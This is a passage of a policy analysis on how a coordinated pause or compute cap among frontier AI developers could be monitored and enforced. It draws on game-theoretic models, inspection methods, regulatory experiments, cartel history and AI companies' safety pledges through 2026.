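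Close rivals have less time to respond to a breach. A follower with as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, so deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Halving the cost of monitoring would lower the critical window to 3.45 months and make a pause possible between these rivals. The two companies in the opening case are about equally strong, so cheap monitoring would matter more to them than to a clear leader and follower.

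Unequal stakes matter because the follower has to want the pause too. If the leader would win 55% of control in a race, and the pause preserves that split, the follower's payoff from mutual restraint falls from 2.5 to 2.32, while its payoff from a successful secret advance stays at 3.2. The follower is then more tempted to cheat and less willing to pay for monitoring. If the leader would win only 45%, the follower gains more from keeping the pause, so it can last until month 25.7.

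The months in these tables are not forecasts, because the cost of monitoring and the payoffs are both illustrative. The model also treats being overtaken by the follower as a decisive loss for the leader. In Gan's simulation, a leader that waited out all 36 months while the follower cheated would fall behind but still finish first, at month 39.6, so a secret advance by the follower would not be decisive if only finishing first mattered.

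The result also changes in the harsher variant of Gan's model, where a race carries an 80% risk and the leader would at first rather wait than respond to a breach. The leader's threat to restart becomes credible only after 6.1 months of safety research, and the pause can hold only from then until month 10.4.

Deterring a breach is also a weaker goal than preventing one. With the minimum monitoring, a secret advance would still succeed 68% of the time. Cutting that to 10% at the start of the pause would require monitoring of about m = 0.19, which would lower each country's payoff by 5.2, more than three times what it gains from the pause. With the most monitoring both countries would accept, a secret advance would still have a 51% chance of success. That risk is tolerable if both governments calculate as the model assumes, but much less so if one of them is overconfident or just wants to win.

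In the model, every finding is true and public, so the countries never argue about whether a breach occurred. Two months of argument would have the same effect as two months of restarting, and would move the last date from month 18.9 to month 10.9. Settling in advance what counts as proof could therefore add months to the life of an agreement, and is probably the most valuable use of communication here.

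### What outsiders can see

To check a compute limit, an inspector has to find all the chips and work out what they are doing. Satellite images can help with large data centres, whose cooling equipment sets them apart from other buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably find undisguised sites above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100 chips. A site with 1,000 chips uses the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or a supermarket. One with 100 chips fits in a 12-metre container, and millions of ordinary commercial customers each draw at least as much power.

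The estimate rests on one analysis, in which a classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. Deliberate concealment would make detection harder, and the estimate doesn't rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

Whether these gaps matter depends on the cap. Four of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training runs above a cap, which ranges from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. The draft treaty implies that sixteen H100s take a week to perform 10^22 operations. At that rate, a hidden site with 10,000 chips would pass 10^24 in about a day but need three years to reach 10^27. Even the container with 100 chips would pass 10^24 in about four months. Inspectors could therefore enforce a high cap largely by looking for big buildings, but that method would not work for a low cap. As better algorithms make smaller runs dangerous,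 the parties would have to lower the cap towards the range where detection fails.

Chip records can help detect a breach. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that investigators could trace all but about a million of the rest. Tracking new chips from the factory should be easier, because few firms make them.

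For two well-known companies, secret use of known chips is probably a bigger problem than secret chips. A data centre looks much the same from above whether the company is using it to answer customers' questions or to train a new model, and its total power use may not distinguish the two either. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record the data passing in and out of a group of chips. This would provide raw evidence of how the company used the chips, but someone would still have to judge whether that use complied with the agreement. The method doesn't cover chips that a company fails to declare.

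Small experiments are the hardest to catch. Scher cites an analysis that found researchers had developed about half of the new techniques behind two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s. But ideas that work in small experiments often fail in larger ones, so a company would eventually have to run bigger and more visible tests to learn which of its ideas were worth using.

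A deployment limit is much easier to check from outside. If a company releases a banned model to the public, its rivals can see it the same day. They can also respond quickly if they have finished models of their own waiting, so L is short and the threat of retaliation is strong. But a company could quietly give a few customers access, or use the model in its own research, without anyone outside noticing. A developer also can't undo a release once it has published the model for download, because people keep copies.

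| Source of evidence | Under a compute limit | Under a deployment limit | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip records | Show who owns most chips, but not how they use them | Little help | Usable but incomplete |
| Satellite images and power data | Can reveal large undeclared sites | Little help | Usable above about 10 megawatts if nobody hides the site |
| On-site inspection | Can check equipment and records | Can check who has access to a model | Ready, but not continuous |
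| Embedded evaluators | Can follow research as it happens | Can see internal use and unreleased models | Precedents exist in other industries; results depend on access |
| Public release | Reveals a breach only after the research is done | Reveals a breach at once | Needs no new technology |

On-site inspection is the most mature way to look inside a company. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates it as deployable now, but warns that it takes a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. The paper also describes a four-level scale of assurance for AI audits. The highest level combines short-notice visits, hardware tests and continuous monitoring for deception, and the researchers who devised the scale say that level isn't yet feasible. In 2026, then, inspectors can visit data centres and check what companies tell them, but they can't guarantee that they will catch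 a company determined to deceive them.

Auditors who stay on site could close part of this gap. Scher points to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. An on-site auditor could notice a breach within days, while one who visits annually might miss it for a year. But the normal operation of a nuclear plant is well understood, whereas an AI auditor would have to tell permitted research from banned research that uses the same chips and much of the same code. Scher suggests that AI systems could screen the code, but auditors would then need to know that the company had submitted all of it and that nobody had fooled the screening system.

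A legal right to inspect also does little if nobody uses it. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which has no right to refuse. According to Scher, no member has ever demanded one. Asking for an inspection amounts to accusing someone, a problem that routine visits avoid.

### Talk when the evidence is unreliable

Inspectors will sometimes report a breach that didn't happen or miss one that did. *"I'm just a soul whose intentions are good"* (Arechar, Dreber, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2017) tested whether talk helps in this situation. People played a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which the computer sometimes reversed the action they had chosen. They could tell their partner which action they had intended, but the partner couldn't check.

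Most people told the truth. Messages increased cooperation when cooperation was very rewarding, but reduced it when the rewards were lower. An explanation such as "the overrun was an accident" can therefore save a limit that the parties already have good reason to keep. It doesn't appear to give them that reason, and it may do harm where the temptation to cheat is strong.

*Negotiating Cooperation under Uncertainty*, by Dvorak and Fehrler (2024), compared games in which players saw each other's actions exactly with games in which they saw only unreliable signals, either the same signal for both players or a separate one for each. Communication raised joint earnings in every case. But when the signals were unreliable, cooperation was stable only if players could talk before every round. Talking also made players slower to punish an apparent breach and more willing to resume cooperation after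 one.

This patience is useful when most alarms are false, because it keeps a single bad reading from starting a permanent race, but it is dangerous when a breach can quickly become decisive. Suppose two companies can safely wait up to four quarters after a breach before responding, and inspectors need three to find it. If the companies then spend two more quarters discussing whether the finding was a mistake, their threat to respond no longer deters anyone. They could keep the benefit of talking by meeting every month and fixing a deadline in advance, after which an unexplained overrun counts as a breach.

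## The oversight body as a party with its own incentives

When a developer misses the deadline for explaining an overrun, someone has to rule that the overrun was a breach. Two rivals would each judge the other more harshly than themselves, so most proposals give the job to an oversight body. The calculations so far have assumed that this body finds breaches with a fixed probability. In practice, its staff decide how often to look, what to overlook and whom to tell.

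A regulator trains no models, so unlike a developer, it gains nothing from exceeding the cap. It may also have powers that developers lack, such as fining a company or stopping a training run. But it can still fail to keep its side of the arrangement by skipping inspections to save money or avoid a dispute, demanding more than the developers agreed to, or leaking one company's secrets to another.

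Leaks alone can weaken a limit. Suppose secrets lost through inspections reduce each developer's payoff by an average of 0.5 a quarter while the cap lasts. In the base example, R falls from 3 to 2.5 and T from 5 to 4.5, but P stays at 1 because inspections stop when the cap collapses. The lowest discount factor at which the grim trigger works then rises from 0.5 to about 0.57.

### Why a heavier fine may not reduce violations

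Lax checking is the subject of the inspection game, which Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, set out and then tested on people. In each period a developer decides whether to violate the cap and a regulator decides whether to inspect, and neither knows what the other has chosen. Suppose a violation gains the developer 10, the fine is 50, an inspection costs the regulator 1, and catching a violation is worth 20 to it. The developer's payoff comes first in each cell:

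| | Regulator inspects | Regulator does not inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Developer violates | −40, 19 | 10, 0 |
| Developer complies | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

No fixed pair of choices is stable. If the regulator always inspects, the developer complies, and the inspections are then a waste of money. If the regulator never inspects, the developer violates, and an inspection would pay. Each therefore has to be unpredictable, and the equilibrium is the pair of probabilities at which neither can gain by changing its own:

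- The developer gains nothing on average from a violation when 10 equals 50 times the chance of an inspection, so the regulator inspects 20% of the time.
- The regulator gains nothing on average from an inspection when 1 equals 20 times the chance of a violation, so the developer violates 5% of the time.

If the developer makes this choice once a quarter, a two-year cap has a 34% chance of at least one violation.

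Doubling the fine to 100 halves the inspection rate to 10% and leaves the violation rate at 5%. With a heavier fine, fewer inspections are enough to make violations unprofitable, so the regulator saves money. The violation rate doesn't change because it depends only on the regulator's cost of inspecting and its reward for catching a violation, which are still 1 and 20.

This result depends on the assumptions that the regulator decides each time whether an inspection is worth its cost, and that the size of the fine doesn't affect its reward. If the regulator kept 40% of each fine instead of getting a fixed 20, doubling the fine would raise its reward to 40 and cut violations to 2.5%. Halving the cost of an inspection would cut violations by the same amount. But a regulator that earns more from each violation it finds also has more reason to call an honest mistake a violation.

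The result also changes if the regulator can commit to an inspection rate. *Inspection games*, a survey by Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), describes an inspector who becomes the leader in the game by announcing a strategy and committing to it. If the regulator commits to inspecting 21% of the time, the developer loses 0.5 on average by violating, so it complies. A fine of 100 now brings a real saving, because an 11% rate is enough.

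Once it commits, the regulator pays for inspections that never find anything. Based on the payoffs in the table alone, it would do better to stop inspecting, so commitment makes sense only if the regulator cares about violations themselves and not just about catching them. If it values the harm from each violation at h, it loses 0.05h per period without commitment and 0.21 with it, so it should commit when h is above about 4.

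A legislature could help by fixing the number of inspections in law and having a public lottery choose the dates. A mere promise to inspect is fragile because enforcement can change sharply within a few years. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) reports that the US Environmental Protection Agency's enforcement actions under the Clean Water Act had fallen by 1982 to 27% of their 1977 peak. After a political backlash, they were 30% above the 1977 level in 1984. A swing of that kind could easily happen during a two-year cap on AI research.

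Higher fines deter real people more than the theory predicts. Rauhut and Junker had 196 people in Leipzig play a version of the game in which some players could steal from each other and others could pay to inspect them. When the fine rose from 6 points to 25, the theory predicted that the theft rate would stay at 50% and the inspection rate would drop from 83% to 20%. Instead, both rates fell. Inspectors checked less often than predicted under the low fine and more often under the high one, so thieves had good reason to steal less when fines were high. A company with lawyers who study the regulator's budget might behave more as the theory predicts than these players did.

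Fines can also be so heavy that regulators hesitate to impose them. *The Impact of Fine Size and Uncertainty on Punishment and Deterrence* (2015) presents a model in which higher fines may make enforcers less willing to punish when the law is unclear, which weakens deterrence. An official who is only fairly sure that a developer broke a compute cap might well issue a warning instead of a fine that could bankrupt the developer.

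### Flexible enforcement in return for good faith

The inspection game is a single encounter, but a regulator and a developer deal with each other for years. Scholz (1984), in *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement*, models their dealings as a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The agency can be flexible about technical violations or enforce every rule to the letter. The firm can comply in good faith or evade. The example has a polluting firm, with its yearly costs first and the yearly cut in pollution second:

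| | Agency is flexible | Agency enforces to the letter |
|---|---|---|
| Firm complies in good faith | $2 million, 100 tons | $4 million, 125 tons |
| Firm evades | $1 million, 50 tons | $3 million, 75 tons |

Scholz based the example loosely on two Californian cases. One firm changed its production process and cut emissions more than the legally required scrubber would have, at a lower cost. Another fought the agency for years, then installed the smallest scrubber the law allowed and ran it as little as possible. The numbers are illustrative, but they reflect each side's reasons to be wary. A firm may fool a flexible agency, and an agency may accept a firm's voluntary improvements and then insist on the scrubber as well.

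The agency can overcome this with tit for tat, by enforcing strictly against any firm that evaded last time and being flexible with the others. A firm facing this agency does best by complying if its discount factor is at least 0.5. Scholz puts a typical company's discount factor at about 0.8.

Under a compute cap, the oversight body might show flexibility by letting a company exceed the cap for a week to finish a safety test. In return, the company might show good faith by reporting its own overruns and not exploiting gaps in the rules. This exchange is valuable because nobody can write a rule for every kind of research.

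In a second example, which starts from a minimum discount factor of 0.67, Scholz shows what makes the exchange easier or harder to sustain:

| Change | Minimum discount factor |
|---|---|
| None | 0.67 |
| Flexible enforcement cuts the firm's costs by 10% | 0.23 |
| Firms pay smaller penalties if they comply, and if the agency is flexible | 0.24 |
| The agency asks compliant firms for improvements that cost them another 1.6% | 0.92 |

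The result depends only on the discounts for better behaviour, not on the $1,000 expected penalty for evasive firms under strict enforcement (third row), although a larger penalty leaves room for larger discounts. In the last row, a little overreach is enough to make cooperation unattractive to all but the most patient firms.

Ayres and Braithwaite also recommend tit for tat, as part of what they call responsive regulation. They picture the regulator's responses as a pyramid, with the harsher ones higher up and used more rarely. To enforce a compute cap, a regulator might begin with a private conversation, then issue a public warning, then fine the company, and finally suspend its training runs. If the company starts to comply, the regulator returns to milder responses. Ayres and Braithwaite argue that the tougher the final step is, the less often the regulator will need it and the more it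 can achieve by talking.

This can be consistent with the inspection game, where a heavier fine only led to fewer inspections, because tit for tat assumes that the regulator keeps checking even when most companies comply. If the severe penalties at the top of the pyramid become an excuse to cut the inspection budget, talk is no longer backed by a credible threat.

Delay is a bigger problem for AI. With the base payoffs and a discount factor of 0.9, a threat can still deter if the punishment comes up to six quarters after the violation. If detection takes three quarters, and a conversation, a warning and a fine take one each, all six pass before the regulator suspends the company's training runs. The regulator could instead start with talk for small or self-reported overruns and go straight to suspension for a large one that the company hid.

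Years of friendly dealings can also lead to capture, where the regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees. Ayres and Braithwaite accept that policies that help regulators and industry cooperate also make capture and corruption more likely. The danger is probably high in AI, where few companies do frontier research and an inspector with the right skills could expect a job offer from one of them.

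They respond by proposing a third party, such as a public-interest group, with enough power to keep the regulator from striking private bargains. They also argue that some forms of capture are beneficial. Under a compute cap, a third party would have to see company secrets to judge the regulator's decisions, so this remedy for lax checking could make leaks more likely. The group could instead see only how many inspections took place, how large any overruns were and what the regulator did about them. It could then tell if the regulator had stopped checking, but not if the regulator had accepted a bad technical excuse.

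### When a weak regulator is worse than none

In the commons experiments with students, rules from outside worked less well than rules the group had voted for. Cardenas, Stranlund and Willis (2000), in *Local environmental control and institutional crowding-out*, tested an outside rule on people in rural Colombia who live off shared forests. The numbers here come from Cardenas and colleagues' 1999 manuscript.

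In each round, the eight members of a group chose how many months, from zero to eight, to spend collecting firewood. More collecting worsened everyone's water. A group did best if each member spent one month and earned 645 points. Selfish players would each spend six months and earn about 155.

All 14 groups began with at least eight rounds without talk or rules. After that, nine groups could talk for three minutes before each round. The other five could not talk but had a quota of one month. Each member had a one in 16 chance of an audit, with a fine of 100 points for every month over the quota. The expected fine was therefore 6.25 points for each extra month, too little to make a selfish player keep to the quota. But it should have reduced such a player's choice from six months to five and raised earnings to 268.

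| Average earnings per person per round | Last three rounds before the change | First three rounds after it | Last three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine groups that could talk | 369 | 455 | 470 |
| Five groups with the quota | 403 | 537 | 366 |

At first, the quota reduced firewood collection more than talking did. Then people learned how rarely anyone was penalized for breaking it, and by the end they were collecting as much as before, while the groups that talked kept their gains. Cardenas and colleagues conclude that the rule crowded out people's concern for the group. Before the quota, players collected much less than would have served them best individually. By the end, players in four of the five quota groups were collecting almost exactly as much as a selfish player would.

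The evidence that the quota left people worse off than no rule is fairly weak. The fall from 403 to 366 is not significant at the 5% level (p = 0.07), and the quota groups earned more over all the later rounds than they had before the quota. Results also differed greatly among the five groups. The average for four of them fell from 373 to 296, but the fifth ended at 641, almost the maximum. That group had already been more cooperative than the others, so its members may have used the quota as a target. No group had both talk and the quota, so the experiment can't show whether talk would have made the quota work.

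In *Crowding out Citizenship*, Ostrom (2000) objects to the presumption that outside authorities must solve all such problems, because it rests on a single model of selfish behaviour that experiments have contradicted. The model matters because, in the Colombian case, a weak rule would have raised selfish people's earnings from 155 to 268, but it failed with people who were already earning about 400 through their own restraint.

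Companies that follow only their profits have little voluntary restraint for a weak regulator to crowd out. The risk of crowding it out is greater if a limit relies on researchers and managers who hold back because they think it is right. Once a quota and a small fine exist, they may treat the fine as the price of exceeding the cap.

A weak regulator can also do harm by replacing the parties' own threats. In the base example with a discount factor of 0.8, the grim trigger deters both developers. Suppose they leave enforcement to a regulator that finds a breach in 10% of quarters and imposes a fine of 5. B then averages 4.5 a quarter by cheating, more than the 3 it gets from restraint, and A has given up the threat that deterred B. The developers can avoid this by keeping the right to suspend the cap themselves if the regulator doesn't act by a set date.

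### Regulators with a reputation to lose

A public reputation gives a regulator another reason to check properly. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025) uses a game in which users choose whether to trust an AI system, developers choose whether to make it safe, and regulators choose whether to enforce the rules. When users adopt a system, the developer and the regulator each gain 4. The regulator's gain represents benefits such as tax revenue. Safe development costs the developer 0.5, a fine costs the developer 1.5, and enforcement costs the regulator either 0.5 or 5.

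If users trust the system whatever the regulator does, a regulator facing a safe developer prefers to be lax, because its payoff is 4 if it is lax and 3.5 if it enforces at the lower cost. The developer then prefers to cut corners. If users can see the regulator's reputation and adopt only when it enforces the rules, a lax regulator gets nothing. The regulator then does better by enforcing, and the developer does better with a safe system (3.5) than with an unsafe one (2.5). But when enforcement costs 5, which is more than the regulator gains from adoption, even a regulator with a public reputation prefers to be lax.

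This reasoning applies better to a limit on deployment than to a cap on research compute, since users don't choose a product by how much compute its developer used for experiments. With a cap, the regulator's reputation would have to matter to the other developers, who could leave the agreement if the regulator were known for missing breaches.

Buscemi and colleagues then had language models play all three roles, without letting them talk to each other. In single-round games, public reputations moved agents based on OpenAI's GPT-4o towards trust, enforcement and safe development. Agents based on Mistral Large still showed little trust. Both models are old, and a one-round game is a poor test of reputation. But the difference between the models is a warning to any oversight body planning to use a model to help with enforcement.

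### Penalties that deter cheating and joining

A voluntary agreement needs companies to join before anyone can punish them for breaking it. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, study this in a simulated population of 100 companies that race in pairs and tend to copy whichever strategy earns more. As in the race experiments, an unsafe company moves 1.5 times as fast as a safe one but may lose everything at the end. With this speed, the outcome without penalties depends on the risk of that loss:

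- Below 33%, two unsafe companies earn more than two safe ones, and unsafe development spreads.
- Between 33% and 78%, two safe companies would earn more, but unsafe development still spreads.
- Above 78%, safe development spreads by itself.

Penalizing all unsafe development helps in the middle range of risk but suppresses profitable risk-taking in the lowest range. Han and colleagues therefore let each pair of companies pledge to each other to develop safely, and they slow down only companies that break the pledge. In the simulations, companies that openly refuse to pledge do best when the risk is low. In the lower part of the middle range, the most successful companies keep their pledges and punish partners that don't. Where punishing slows the punisher as much as the offender, some companies that make false pledges also survive.

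Companies join in the middle range because pledgers hold back only for other pledgers, so a company that refuses faces an unsafe rival. That works between two companies, but among ten, the nine that signed would have to abandon the cap to punish the one that didn't. The model also includes only the companies' own gains and losses. If an unsafe system can harm people outside the companies, unsafe development may be bad even in the lowest range, and exempting honest refusers looks much less attractive.

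Heavier penalties deter cheating, but they can also deter companies from joining, because an audit can wrongly penalize a company that complies. Suppose the cap takes effect only if both developers join, and an audit wrongly finds a breach by a compliant company in 5% of quarters. Joining and complying then earns a developer, on average, 3 a quarter minus 5% of the fine, while refusing leads to a race and earns 1. A developer therefore joins only if the fine is below 40.

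Without the threat of retaliation, a fine deters cheating only if it outweighs the gain from cheating for one quarter, T − R. Honest companies are sometimes fined by mistake, so only the increase in a company's chance of being fined when it cheats counts towards deterrence. The table shows the fine needed to deter cheating at each detection rate.

| Payoff from cheating (T) | Breach found in 10% of quarters | In 20% | In 50% |
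|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40 | 13.3 | 4.4 |
| 6.5 | 70 | 23.3 | 7.8 |
| 9 | 120 | 40 | 13.3 |

When audits find only 10% of breaches, any fine large enough to deter cheating is too large for an honest developer to accept. At 20%, a suitable fine exists for the first two developers but not the third. At 50%, a fine of 14 would deter all three and cost an honest company only 0.7 a quarter. A regulator that wants companies to sign should therefore spend on better audits before it asks for heavier fines. It could also reserve the heaviest fines for breaches a company hid, so that an honest company can limit its risk by reporting its own overruns.

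A company may also refuse to join because it can't rule out becoming desperate later. The agreement could let it leave openly after a notice period, while keeping heavy fines for secret breaches. That period would have to be long enough for the others to restart their own research.

None of this helps if the others would keep the cap even when one company refuses to join. Even with no fine, that company would get 5 by staying out and 3 by joining, and any fine would widen the gap. The parties then have to make the cap depend on everyone joining, deny outsiders something they need, such as chips, or persuade a government to impose the limit on all of them.

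## How cartels and AI developers have kept or broken agreed limits

Companies have long formed cartels, in which competitors agree to restrict output or keep prices up. One rival can wreck such an agreement by staying out. Most countries ban cartels, so members can't sue each other for breaking the agreement. Each member is tempted to sell extra in secret, just as each of the two developers is tempted to exceed the cap. Cartels harm their customers, whereas a cap on AI research should protect people, but cartels offer the best-documented evidence of how long rivals with money at stake can restrain themselves without a court.

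### How long cartels last and what ends them

Levenstein and Suslow (2006), in *What Determines Cartel Success?*, reviewed studies of cartels from many industries and periods. The average cartel lasted about five years, but many collapsed within a year, many others lasted five to ten years, and some survived for decades. If the risk of collapse were constant, a five-year average would imply a 5% risk each quarter and about a 66% chance of lasting two years. The many early collapses suggest that the risk is higher at first, so an agreed limit that survived its first year would have better prospects than a new one. These figures are rough because researchers know mainly about cartels that the authorities caught or that operated legally and kept records.

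Cheating ended some cartels, but Levenstein and Suslow conclude that new competitors and changing conditions were bigger problems. When demand shifted or one member grew, the old division of the market no longer suited everyone, and price wars often broke out while members bargained over a new one. A compute cap could also fail without anyone cheating if a company outside the agreement caught up, or if better algorithms made the agreed limit far too high.

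Their later study of international cartels, *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (2011), compares how members dealt with these strains. Cartels were less likely to break up if they had a plan for compensating members when sales departed from the agreed shares, and more likely to break up if they retaliated against apparent cheating. Retaliation may not have caused the break-ups, since cartels with more cheating have more to retaliate against. Still, the result gives some reason to doubt that developers will keep to a limit because they fear that breaking it would start a race. A firm's own financial position also affected how long its cartel lasted, while market interest rates did not. That is consistent with a start-up breaking a cap because it is running out of money.

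In the early 1990s, citric acid makers agreed that a company that sold more than its quota in one year had to buy from the companies that had sold less. This took back part of the gain from overselling and compensated those that had lost sales, without starting a price war. AI developers could similarly require a company that exceeded its compute allowance to give up the same amount in the next quarter. The scheme would work less well for research than for citric acid, because the company would keep whatever it had learned from the extra experiments.

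### What rivals use their meetings for

In *Rules, Communication, and Collusion*, Genesove and Mullin (2001) studied notes from the weekly meetings of the Sugar Institute, a trade association of 14 firms that refined nearly all the cane sugar in the United States. The Institute ran from the end of 1927 until the Supreme Court ruled against it in 1936. Its members agreed to do business in a uniform way and to stop giving secret discounts, which made price cuts easier for rivals to see, but they did not fix a price or a quantity.

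At the meetings, members worked out how the rules applied to unforeseen cases and adjusted them. A firm could explain an unusual sale before its rivals mistook it for cheating, and when one firm accused another, members discussed whether it had broken the rules. Firms did cheat, but the others retaliated only to a limited extent, partly because the refiners' contracts with selling agents made a quick response difficult. This is very different from a grim trigger, in which one violation ends cooperation for good.

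Among the sugar refiners, talk did much of what theory expects punishment to do. This was possible partly because a secret discount on sugar wins a few customers, not the whole market. The refiners' choice of rule is probably the more useful lesson for AI. They limited the practices that hid price cuts, and prices then rose. Developers might similarly start with a common way of reporting large training runs, including advance notice of any safety experiment that would appear to exceed the compute limit.

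In laboratory markets, researchers can allow or prevent communication while keeping everything else the same. For *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion*, Fonseca and Normann (2012) had people act as sellers in markets of two, four, six or eight firms. Talking raised profits in markets of every size, but it helped most in medium-sized ones, probably because pairs often collude without talking and large groups struggle to collude even when they can talk. Sellers talked to agree on prices and settle disputes, and they kept colluding after the researchers stopped letting them talk. Frontier AI has a handful of leading developers, which is about the number of firms for which talking helped most. But these sellers had only just stopped talking, so the experiment doesn't show how long an agreement lasts once its members stop meeting.

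In Cooper and Kühn's experiment, by contrast, talk worked best when people used it to organise punishment. They made credible threats only when they could write freely, even though the fixed set of messages used for comparison also allowed for a threat. A standard form for quarterly compute disclosures would therefore be a poor place to establish what happens after a breach.

The refiners often did not know whether a rival had cheated, so a meeting that established the facts prevented needless price wars. The sellers in Cooper and Kühn's laboratory experiment could see what had happened, but they needed to agree on how to respond. AI developers have both problems. For internal research, they would first need to establish whether a rival had broken the limit. Everyone can see a public release, so in that case they would need to agree on how to respond.

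### Chemical plants and nuclear plants

Industries have also tried to restrain themselves for safety. After a leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal killed thousands of people in 1984, American chemical companies launched a programme called Responsible Care, whose members promised to follow common environmental and safety codes. In its early years, the trade association did not publicly penalise or expel members that ignored the codes. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members' pollution with that of other chemical companies. They found no sign that joining sped up improvement, and some evidence that members improved more slowly. The programme seems to have attracted companies that wanted the reputation of membership more than they wanted to improve their practices.

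The American nuclear industry did better with a tougher arrangement. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the companies that ran reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends experienced staff to inspect and grade each plant. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) describes how the institute presented the grades to the companies' chief executives at their meetings, so the head of a badly run plant had to face the others. Poor grades could also raise a plant's insurance costs. A federal regulator backed up the institute with the power to close plants, and in 1987 it closed Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania after finding operators asleep on duty.

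The reactor operators had a strong reason to police each other, because another accident anywhere could have shut down the whole industry. They also did not compete much for customers, so one company rarely gained from another's caution. AI developers share the first reason to some extent, since a disaster at one company could bring harsh rules for all. But they do compete for customers, so an institute that relied on embarrassment among AI executives would require them to accept criticism from their competitors.

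### What AI developers have promised since 2023

AI developers' own pledges look more like early Responsible Care than like the nuclear institute. Most concern testing, disclosure or a company's own plans.

| Pledge or action | What it limited | Who could check | Cost of a breach | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Release without safety testing | Nobody named | Bad publicity | Signatories met about half of the criteria in one assessment |
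| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Models above risk thresholds that each company set | Mainly the company | Bad publicity | Twelve companies had published policies by the end of 2025 |
| Anthropic's pause pledge, 2023 | Its own training without adequate safeguards | Mainly Anthropic | Bad publicity | Anthropic weakened it in February 2026 |
| Evaluator pledges, September 2026 | No research or release directly | Outside evaluators | A damaging report | Anthropic has begun; a critic says access falls short |
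| White House accord, September 2026 | No compute or release directly | External auditors | No legal penalty | Auditors due by the end of the year |
| OpenAI's pause, September 2026 | Training and testing of its most capable models | Mainly OpenAI | Bad publicity | OpenAI reports a competitive cost |
| Anthropic's delay, November 2026 | Start of its next model's main training | Anthropic and its evaluators | Bad publicity | In force until at least January 2027 |

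In July 2023, seven companies promised the White House to make sure their products were safe before release. They accepted third-party oversight, but the agreements did not establish who would hold them accountable (Improve the News, *Leading tech firms agree to White House AI safeguards*). More companies signed later. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 signatories on what they had publicly disclosed. The average was just over half of the available points, and OpenAI scored highest with 83%. The average for protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, was 17%, with 11 companies scoring zero.

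Those scores measure what companies disclose as well as what they do, and a company has good reasons not to describe its security in public. The low scores still matter even if some companies did more than they disclosed, because a rival can't rely on a promise without seeing whether the promise was kept.

The commitments that companies made at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 came closer to a limit. Each signatory promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below them. Twenty companies eventually signed. By December 2025, the evaluation organisation METR counted twelve companies with published safety policies of this kind. The weakness is that each company sets its own thresholds, so two companies can both keep the promise while one trains a model that the other would have stopped.

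Anthropic had already made a similar promise on its own in its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, which committed it to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. A rewritten policy took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company had dropped that pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

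The change fits the payoffs, since a company that pauses alone gets S, which is worse when a rival is close behind. Anthropic could also rewrite the policy without any rival's consent, and it faced no penalty for doing so. The new condition makes the promise less useful to others because they don't know how large Anthropic thinks its lead is.

### From a request for brakes to a promise of inspectors

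In June 2026, Anthropic called for a mechanism that would let leading developers and governments slow or temporarily pause frontier development together (Quartz, 2026), which its own policy could not provide. Anthropic argued that a meaningful slowdown would need several well-resourced developers in more than one country, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reported that the company planned to spend the following months bringing governments, researchers and rivals together to find out whether this could work.

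Senior people at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta signed the July employee statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, which took up the same idea. It set no limits that anyone could breach. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the statement asks for the ability to brake rather than a pause, and that the signatories disagreed about what should come next. John Schulman of Thinking Machines hoped the companies would design the mechanisms voluntarily, even before the government got involved. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he still preferred planning ahead to panicking in a crisis.

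The statement may have helped simply because so many people signed it publicly. In a stag hunt, each side needs to know that the other would also rather hold back. Over a thousand signatures are some evidence of that, but employees don't decide what their companies do.

The chief executives spoke in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company admits embedded evaluators and gives them access like an employee's.
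2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law requires it.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed only to the first step, which does not limit research but would make a later limit easier to check. Only the second step contains a shared limit.

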